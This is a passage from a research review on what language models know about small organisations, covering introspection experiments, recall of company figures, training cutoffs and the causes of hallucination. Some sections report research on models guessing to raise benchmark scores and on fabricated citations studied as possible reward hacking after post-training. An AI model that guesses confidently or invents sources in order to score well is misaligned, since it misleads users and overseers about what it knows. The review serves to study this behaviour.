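Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that results like these show less than they seem to. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on something inside the model that an observer could not work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning the model must represent a fact about its own processing, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely react to that processing. A thermostat reliably reacts to temperature without representing anything about its own workings, and a circuit in a model could trigger the words "my activations were altered" in the same way.

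They first examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In one experiment, another team gave a model a prompt containing a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The team measured how strongly the true and false answers each showed up in the model's activations, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level after seeing some examples. The model did better than chance, which seemed to show that it had access to its own beliefs.

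Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that received only the numerical codes a model assigns to two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before processing them in context. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the classifier predicted the level for the true answer with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent for the model itself. For the false answer, the figures were 50 and 42 per cent. The researchers suspect that the classifiers picked up simple properties such as how common a name is. A model could therefore succeed at the task without examining its own internal workings, although the finding does not prove that the models failed to do so. A model that rates its knowledge of a charity as poor could likewise be relying on how rare the name looks.

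Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injection does not appear in the input. Singh and colleagues questioned what the models were detecting. With only normal and injected trials, a model that notices something odd will score as well as one that recognises interference with its activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a concept and must bring it up.

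Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9 per cent of real injections and in none of the normal trials, a pattern much like Claude's. But it also reported one in 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. It labelled real injections correctly 40.2 per cent of the time and called them prompt manipulation 37.6 per cent of the time. These models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying its source.

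The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which only Anthropic can modify, so Claude might have passed. They also accept that developers could probably train a model to tell the two conditions apart. But they object to treating success in the simpler test as proof of self-monitoring.

A follow-up study suggests that some of the tests are easier than they sound. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They compared its answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe identified the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model scored 11.1 per cent, exactly chance. In the released base model, the probe scored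 99.1 per cent and the model scored 89.6 per cent.

So information can be present in a model's activations long before the model can report it. The probe even scored 37.2 per cent on an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 11 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. A disturbance this large leaves a conspicuous trace, and a model could learn to report it without having wider access to its own computation. The model's score also depended on where the researchers injected the disturbance, falling from 89.6 per cent to 37.7 per cent when they injected it six layers later. Rubin and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out introspection, and their probe does not show which information the model used to answer.

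This dispute matters less when the question is what the training data said about an organisation. An injected vector is in the activations when the model answers. After training, though, the model keeps only its weights and not the pages it was trained on, so even perfect awareness of its current activations would not let it recover the Tarn Valley Water Trust's page.

### What models can report about themselves

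There is better evidence that models can report on their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage without special training. On tasks such as predicting a particular word of a reply before writing it, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

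Singh and colleagues accept that the first of these results meets the privileged-access condition, but point out that a model could succeed by simulating its likely reply internally and reading the answer from it. Although this would give the model a real advantage over an outsider, it would depend entirely on the model's present weights and would reveal nothing about which documents produced them.

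Fine-tuning experiments come closer to the question of training data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No example named the city behind a label, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. When the researchers then asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time on average.

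The model had combined evidence from many documents into a fact that none of them stated. It did so with no training examples in its prompt, and it did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. In another test, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on from the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

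Models can also report tendencies they acquired this way. Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. That team fine-tuned two OpenAI models to make choices, such as between flats, on behalf of 100 imaginary people, according to random weightings of five features. The training data consisted of 5,000 example choices and never stated the weightings. When the team asked the models how much each feature mattered, their answers correlated with the weightings behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models without the fine-tuning showed almost no correlation, so common sense could not explain the result.

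Some reports echo the training examples. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) distinguishes narrow reports, such as "I say the capital of France is Sydney", from broad ones, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". A narrow report paraphrases something in the fine-tuning data, while a broad one describes the habit the model formed from it. The broad report is more useful to someone who already has the data. An organisation trying to learn what the data contained would want the narrow kind, but even a narrow report describes how the model behaves and doesn't show how many examples taught it to behave that way.

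### A pattern is not a list of documents

These results do not suggest that a model could list or count the documents about an organisation, because many different sets of documents can leave a model with the same knowledge. A model could estimate a coin's probability of heads as 0.7 from 70 heads in 100 flips or from 700 in 1,000. It could identify a city as Paris from its distances to Sydney, Lima and Cairo or to three other cities. If a model has learned that the Tarn Valley Water Trust looks after a river, it may have learned this from one page processed seven times or from seven pages processed once each.

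The experiments also made the patterns unusually easy to learn. Treutlein and colleagues used 5,045 examples for each hidden city, so each city made up a fifth of the fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them last. The trust's nine pages would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. Even under the experiments' easier conditions, the models struggled to define the more complex arithmetic functions in their training data, and did poorly when the researchers mixed two functions without naming either.

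More training might produce better estimates. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, a second round of fine-tuning on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for choices that the round had not covered. A developer with access to its own corpus could similarly train a model on the true document counts for thousands of organisations and test it on others. The model might learn to estimate a count from how familiar a name is, since, as Lindsey notes, earlier work has found circuits that separate known names from unknown ones. The same cue might help it to rank texts by familiarity. But the model would be estimating frequency from what it had retained, so it could correctly put the trust at "fewer than ten documents" and still be unable to identify one of them as a news story on a sister paper's website.

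## How much do models know about particular organisations?

A model can't count the documents it learned from, but researchers can measure how many facts about an organisation it gets right. Listed companies suit this test because they publish accounts every year. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, took 197,011 revenue figures from a commercial database and turned each into a question. The figures cover 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022.

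### The revenue test

Every question used one template, "What was the revenue of", followed by the company's name and the financial year. The researchers gave no examples or hints because they wanted to imitate an investor with little experience of AI. A program extracted the revenue figure from each reply. A figure within 10 per cent of the true revenue counted as correct, any other figure as a hallucination, and a reply without a figure as no answer.

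Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, was correct for 54.17 per cent of companies for 2017 and for 6.32 per cent for 1995. The mix of listed companies changed between those years, which could have distorted the comparison. However, the models also did better on recent years in a repeat test on 430 companies that had been listed throughout the 43 years.

The 10 per cent margin is generous. Many companies' revenue changes by less than that in a year, so a model that had retained only the 2016 figure could repeat it for 2017 and be marked correct. GPT-4o's results showed the same trends with margins of 5 and 20 per cent, but a correct answer may still reflect only a rough idea of the company's size at the time.

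Shah and colleagues also asked three more expensive models, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, 8,600 of the questions and found similar patterns. GPT-4.5 was correct about as often as GPT-4o, but gave fewer wrong figures for the latest years. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well recall more.

### Why large companies get more right and more wrong answers

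To measure the effect of size, the researchers used each company's market value, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. They fitted this formula separately for correct answers and for wrong figures:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year

Here p is the probability of the outcome, and p ÷ (1 − p) is its odds. A tenfold increase in market value multiplies the odds by e^β. For Llama-3-70B, β was 1.0091 for correct answers and 0.1914 for wrong figures, which gives multipliers of about 2.7 and 1.2.

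| Model | Odds of a correct answer, per tenfold rise in market value | Odds of a wrong figure, per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

Correct and wrong answers can both become more common because the model abstains less. Suppose Llama-3-70B has a 20 per cent chance of giving the correct figure for a small company, a 30 per cent chance of giving a wrong one and a 50 per cent chance of giving none. For a company ten times larger, the multipliers raise the chance of a correct figure to about 40 per cent and the chance of a wrong one to about 34 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of no figure.

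In this example, wrong figures make up 38 per cent of the failures for the small company and 57 per cent for the large one. Shah and colleagues calculate their yearly hallucination rates in the same way, as a share of failures only. A high rate for recent years means that a model seldom abstained when it lacked the right figure, not that most of its figures were wrong.

Models also did better on companies that had more individual investors and whose official filings were more readable and downloaded more often. These features tend to go together, so the study can't show which of them matters most, or whether press coverage explains them all.

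The researchers found a similar pattern for Spanish football clubs. They asked Llama-3-70B how many points a club had won in a given season, using 1,676 records of 167 clubs. The odds of a correct answer were about 23 times as high for a top-division club as for a second-division club that finished in the same position in the same season.

### What poor recall implies about the corpus

US-listed companies' filings have been freely available online since 1995 through the Securities and Exchange Commission's EDGAR database, so both the 1995 and the 2017 revenue figures were public long before Meta trained Llama-3-70B. The model's poor recall for 1995 does not show that its corpus lacked the filings. Repetition aids recall, and the corpus may have held each old filing only once, while the 2017 figures also appeared in news stories, investor websites and later reports.

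A public document is not necessarily in a model's training data. Company filings are long and full of tables, so the usual filters for length and symbols may have removed some of them.

### Memorised prices and masked names

Economists need to know what models have memorised because a model that has learned how a share price moved can appear to forecast it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on 8,488 trading days before the model's cutoff in October 2023. Its average error was 0.61 per cent, compared with 16.87 per cent for dates after the cutoff, so the earlier accuracy almost certainly came from training.

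A second version of the test shows that a model can give accurate figures without having memorised them. When the researchers supplied the index levels for the previous two days, GPT-4o's average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64 per cent, close to the 0.50 per cent before it. The index seldom moves far in a day, so the model could estimate each level closely from the previous two. But its figures matched the direction of the day's movement 80.8 per cent of the time before the cutoff and only 54.4 per cent after it.

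GPT-4o also recalled individual companies' share prices and, as in the revenue test, did better for prominent companies and recent periods. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about share prices, market performance and the effects of company announcements, and found significant memorisation in all three.

Removing a company's name doesn't always hide its identity. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements that chief executives make when they present quarterly results. One statement described production delays, order backlogs and a network of design centres. GPT-4o correctly identified it as coming from the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85 per cent of those from each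 of the seven large technology companies in the test.

The model may have worked out some of these identities from the business described, as an analyst could, without having memorised the statement. The result still matters for anyone who tests a model's knowledge by giving it an organisation's name. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that such tests set only a lower bound on what the model knows, because a different prompt may bring out information that the first one missed. A model that gives no information when asked about "Tarn Valley Water Trust" might still identify the charity from a description of its river.

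Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't work either. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5 per cent in particular quarters. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent for later ones.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses recall questions to check whether a model's forecasts rely on memory. If the forecasts are more accurate where the model is more likely to recall the outcome, memory is probably contributing. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) linked differences between models' forecasts and the market's mainly to facts the models had confidently misremembered. Facts they could not recall at all mattered less, so a wrong revenue figure can distort a forecast more than a missing one.

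### Companies outside the United States

Coverage also differs between countries. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each company, both models predicted the share price and earnings six months ahead and wrote a short description of the business. Their training data reportedly ends around mid-2024, so it should not include the outcomes.

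GPT-4.1's price predictions were 2.415 yuan higher on average, about 12.5 per cent of the average actual price, and its descriptions were more positive in tone. Its errors were also larger, by 12.3 per cent for prices and 67.8 per cent for earnings.

The researchers compared these differences with the amount of news about each company in a US and a Chinese news database. GPT-4.1 was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese sources. Where good news was missing from US sources, GPT-4.1's price and earnings forecasts were more pessimistic than DeepSeek's. For companies also listed in the United States, the optimism gap shrank by roughly 30 per cent for prices and 55 per cent for earnings.

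A general prejudice about Chinese companies is less likely to explain the gap between the models, because their predictions did not differ for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and differed little for US companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt.

Cao and colleagues infer from the news experiment that the information was probably missing from GPT-4.1's training data. If the model had learned it weakly, they argue, what it had learned would have offset some of the effect of the added news, which would then have closed only part of the gap. This argument is less convincing than the rest of the study, because a model can rely heavily on text in its prompt whether its training covered the subject thinly or not at all. The added news could therefore close the gap in either case. The experiment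 does show that GPT-4.1 lacked usable information about many of these companies.

### When sources disagree

The tests of revenue and share prices count only one answer to each question as correct, but published sources often disagree about an organisation. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues tested whether models recall both versions of a disputed fact. They started from web pages that a common quality filter would discard, used a model to find pairs of pages that contradicted each other, and wrote questions about the disputed details. They kept a question only if independent public sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it.

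Thirty-two models were asked the remaining 1,094 questions without web search. They were told to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed. The best performer, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52.4 per cent of the time and at least one, with no serious error, 97.6 per cent of the time. Models that can recall one account of an obscure fact therefore often leave out the competing one.

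For questions about people, organisations and events, the 32 models gave both answers found in sources 38.7 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 12.0 per cent for government and civic affairs and 6.2 per cent for consumer products and services. One question asked when Grameen Bank, a Bangladeshi lender to poor households, was founded. Sources gave two years, 1974 and 1976. No model gave both, 27 gave one of them, and five gave neither.

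Giving only one answer can be reasonable. Another question asked how many New Zealand MPs had voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. An early report said 78, and a later one corrected this to 80. A model that answered only 80 would be scored as having partial recall, although most users would prefer that answer. The scores also don't show whether a model learned only one account or learned both and left one out.

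Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each answer in a public web corpus. Models gave both answers more often when the less common answer had more pages, and failed completely less often when the common answer had more. These are only associations, because they did not have most of the models' own training data.

A model that answers 2009 for the Tarn Valley Water Trust may therefore still have been trained on the newspaper story that misprinted the date as 2007. It may have learned only the more common date, or it may have learned both and given one.

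### Different cutoffs for different sources

An answer about an organisation can also be years out of date, even when the model's stated cutoff is recent. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and it is lower when the model predicts the text better.

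Models trained on the Pile best fitted versions of Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The model trained on RedPajama best fitted versions from the middle of 2019, even though its corpus included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched the corpus and found that more than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

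Part of the cause was that new web crawls contain many old pages. The developers' deduplication had also missed copies with small differences, such as changed spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another corpus, RefinedWeb, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the researchers still found Wikipedia text in it that other sites had copied. An organisation that keeps its website out of a corpus may still have its text included through copies on other sites.

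These models are now old, but later tests have also found drops in knowledge well before the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 27B, which Google says has a cutoff of August 2024, on news events. It scored an average of 1.11 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.88 on events from then until May 2024, and 0.13 on later ones. The researchers suggest that early drops like this may reflect different stages of training.

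That explanation is uncertain because more than a dozen of the tested models, from nine developers, showed a drop in February 2023. The drops may share a cause, such as harder questions about events after that date or web data that several developers used.

A lag of this kind may help to explain why all the models Shah and colleagues tested did worse on revenue for 2021 and 2022 than for 2018 to 2020, a question they left open. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so other pages had had little time to repeat the 2022 figures.

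If the trust appointed a new director in 2024, a model with a 2026 cutoff might still name the previous one, because old copies of the staff page outnumbered the new version in its training data. The trust could not use Cheng and colleagues' method to find out which version the model had learned, because the method requires access to the model's token probabilities. The method's results also became less consistent with only 50 documents for each month, and the trust's website has only six pages.

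## Why do models answer fluently when they know little?

A model may answer a question even when it has learned no version of the fact. On 11 November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know.

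The example opens a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements probable even if the corpus contains no errors, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and they first made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

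### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The argument about pretraining compares generating a true statement with classifying a given statement as true or false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is bad at classifying must also be bad at generating.

Any language model can act as a classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. Suppose there are |E| plausible false statements and |V| valid ones. The researchers count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. They then imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in training text, and half are false ones picked at random. The result is:

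error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

A model with no information about which day of the year a charity registered gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model, used as a classifier, rejects every date. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. It accepts no dates, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, and the model in fact names a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

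The factor of two comes from the design of the test. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| when the model generates text, but only 1/(2|E|) in the test. True statements that the model rejects have a less direct effect. A calibrated model gives rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The true statements among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

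The proof assumes a corpus without errors, and the errors in a real corpus should lead the model to make more of them. The proof holds for any model, but it is informative only if false statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability as a group, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, and training would adjust the weights to do so.

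Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid every error, but it would be useless at that task.

### What facts that appear once can tell us

Kalai and colleagues get a more specific bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let N be the number of training examples and s the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

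error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The bound applies when each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and only one way to write it. Each question must also come up as often in use as in training. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count towards s.

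Suppose a corpus states charities' registration days 10 million times, and 2 million of those statements concern a charity whose date appears nowhere else. Then s is 0.20, and with 364 wrong dates per charity the bound is:

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042 − δ ≈ 0.153 − δ

A well-calibrated pretrained model would therefore give a false date in at least 15 per cent of its replies. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about s, here at most 20.4 per cent. With a smaller corpus of only 10,000 statements, the third term grows to 0.90 and the lower bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative.

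The theorem uses the number of facts that appeared once in the corpus to estimate how many never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be of a new species. The theorem does not imply that models get a fact wrong because it appeared only once. A model could memorise every date in its corpus and still be subject to the bound, because the errors would concern charities whose dates the corpus lacked.

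So if the Tarn Valley Water Trust's founding year appeared once in the training data, the theorem allows for a model that can state it correctly. Real models often fail to retain facts they have processed once, which should push their error rates above the bound.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contains an earlier version of the result, which did not cover questions or abstentions. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between hallucinations and facts that appear once in the training data.

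The bound does not explain every hallucination, though. Authors, journals and libraries repeat the titles of publications in many places, so few titles should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That explanation is plausible but separate from the bound, and it could apply equally well to the names of charities.

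### How marking schemes reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does so too rarely because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a slight chance of being right scores better by guessing.

If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points, then

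expected score of a guess = c − (1 − c) × L

An abstention scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score only when c is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). Suppose someone asks a model when the Tarn Valley Water Trust began, and the model's best guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right. The table compares that guess with one that has an 80 per cent chance.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 20 per cent | Expected score at 80 per cent | Guess only above |
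|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 per cent |
| 1 point | −0.6 | 0.6 | 50 per cent |
| 3 points | −2.2 | 0.2 | 75 per cent |
| 9 points | −7.0 | −1.0 | 90 per cent |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking scale could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that searches for the trust's founding year and finds nothing can still score higher by guessing.

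The arithmetic is certain, but it is less clear how much benchmarks shape the models people use. Their influence is indirect, since developers choose data, methods and versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate how accuracy scores can favour guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate on it than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more.

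They then tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions. It also cut correct answers from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

One proposal is to state the marking scheme in the question. When the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the remedy improved GPT-5's score whether the penalty was zero or one point, and the other three models showed the same pattern. But even with the penalty stated, the models still answered too often. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

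People rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers their question about a charity. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary benchmarks have the advantage of resembling real questions more closely in this respect.

### How the strongest models score in late 2026

At least one widely used benchmark now penalises wrong answers. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as business, law, health and software. Its net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

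Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. If only correct answers count, Claude Fable 5.1 comes first with 68 per cent, but its net score implies that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies.

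The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate as a share of failures only, like the company revenue study. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 69 per cent, so when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon's is the lowest, at 4 per cent. Argon's net score is not among the three highest, so it can have answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly.

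A low hallucination rate on its own is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier snapshot of the Artificial Analysis rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score in the same snapshot, at 44.

These scores are a large improvement on November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark and the best models scored only slightly above zero. The comparison probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement shows that developers can train capable models to abstain far more often. We can't tell from these scores how a model would do on a charity with nine web pages.

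### How much the incentives explain

The lower bound on errors applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated by moving probability from uncertain answers to "I don't know". The bound therefore explains where hallucinations come from but does not show that an assistant must produce them.

Some researchers nevertheless think hallucinations are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can avoid hallucinations by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions from a fixed database, does calculations with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The two positions are compatible because this program cannot match the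 truth on every possible input either, but it abstains instead of misleading anyone.

The claim about incentives is harder to test, because developers rarely publish versions of a model trained with different rewards. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested it indirectly by comparing open models before and after post-training. The models answered 900 questions about legal cases, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but rarely cited ones, and some had no correct citation.

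Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in the pretrained models to 56.7 per cent after post-training. Across twelve versions of the models, asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

This fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward causes the behaviour is "possibly, but not proven", since the models may only have been following the instruction to cite something. Pretrained models also tend to give fewer citations, so they have fewer opportunities to invent one. An experiment that changed the reward during training would provide much stronger evidence.

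Whichever explanation is right, the trust may cause an assistant without web search to invent sources by asking it to list them. The models in the study had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the rates may be lower in the largest current models.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

To abstain, a model needs some internal signal that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They classed a subject as known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

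They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into many separate features, to find features that responded to one group and not the other. They scored each candidate for known subjects as follows:

separation = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of subject. One responded to names the model could not recognise, such as "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". It also tended to respond to songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

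To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 assistant 100 questions about unknown subjects and changed its activations while it answered. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so the model could not use that feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

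The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training apparently linked an existing familiarity signal to refusal. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network. The model normally uses this attention to retrieve facts about the name.

Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits inside a Claude model found that a "can't answer" response is active by default and that recognising a name suppresses it. If the model recognises a name but has not learned the fact the user wants, recognition can still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces whatever answer is most probable.

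A model could easily recognise a small organisation's name while knowing little else about it. Suppose the Tarn Valley Water Trust appears in dozens of lists of grant recipients, none of which includes its director's name. The model could treat the trust as familiar and, when a user asks who its director is, give a name that sounds right. It might be more likely to say it doesn't know if asked about a charity it has never come across. The same mechanism might help to explain why the company revenue study found more wrong figures, as well as more correct ones, for larger companies.

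Applying this to organisations is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues' dataset did not include any, but features that work for both songs and cities may well work for charities too. The dataset's classification of subjects as known or unknown was also rough, since a model can correctly guess two facts about a subject it does not know.

### Organisations with similar names

A model can also answer about the wrong organisation. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied cases where common knowledge displaces rarer knowledge that shares some of its wording. When they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" influenced the answer more than "singer" did.

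They measured the effect by training models from scratch on artificial data that contained no false statements. Each dataset had two groups of statements with some tokens in common, a distinctive part and different answers. The researchers then checked how often the model gave the common group's answer to a question about the rare group:

relative hallucination rate = P(common answer, given the rare question) ÷ P(common answer, given the common question)

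The rate rose linearly with the logarithm of P, the number of common statements for each rare one, as P varied from 2 to 100. It rose in the same way with model size and with L, the combined length of the shared and distinctive wording divided by the length of the distinctive wording.

Suppose the Tarn Valley Water Trust has a larger neighbour, the Tarn Valley Wildlife Trust, founded in 1964. If the corpus gives the Wildlife Trust's founding year 500 times and the Water Trust's five times, P is 100. In the question "When did the Tarn Valley Water Trust begin?", only one word in eight distinguishes the two, so L is about 8. Both values make the wrong answer, 1964, more likely. A question that also names the river and describes the trust's work would have more distinguishing words, which should reduce the risk.

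Zhang and colleagues did not test organisations with similar names, and real names differ from their artificial data in many ways. But they also found that frequent knowledge displaced rarer knowledge in Olmo, whose corpus they could search. They found larger models more prone to the effect, but this is less certain to hold today because the models they tested had no more than 13 billion parameters.

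They also reduced the problem by comparing the model's predictions with and without particular words of the prompt, then strengthening the influence of the words the model had given too little weight. This improved factual accuracy by 27.9 per cent on a dataset of overshadowing cases, which suggests that the models had often learned the rarer fact but failed to produce it.

If a chatbot wrongly tells the Water Trust that it began in 1964 and runs three nature reserves, both details may come from accurate documents about the Wildlife Trust. The Water Trust's correct founding year may also be in the model's weights. The trust could therefore be mistaken if it concluded that the model made everything up or that the corpus contained nothing about it.

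## How can knowledge be told apart from plausible text?

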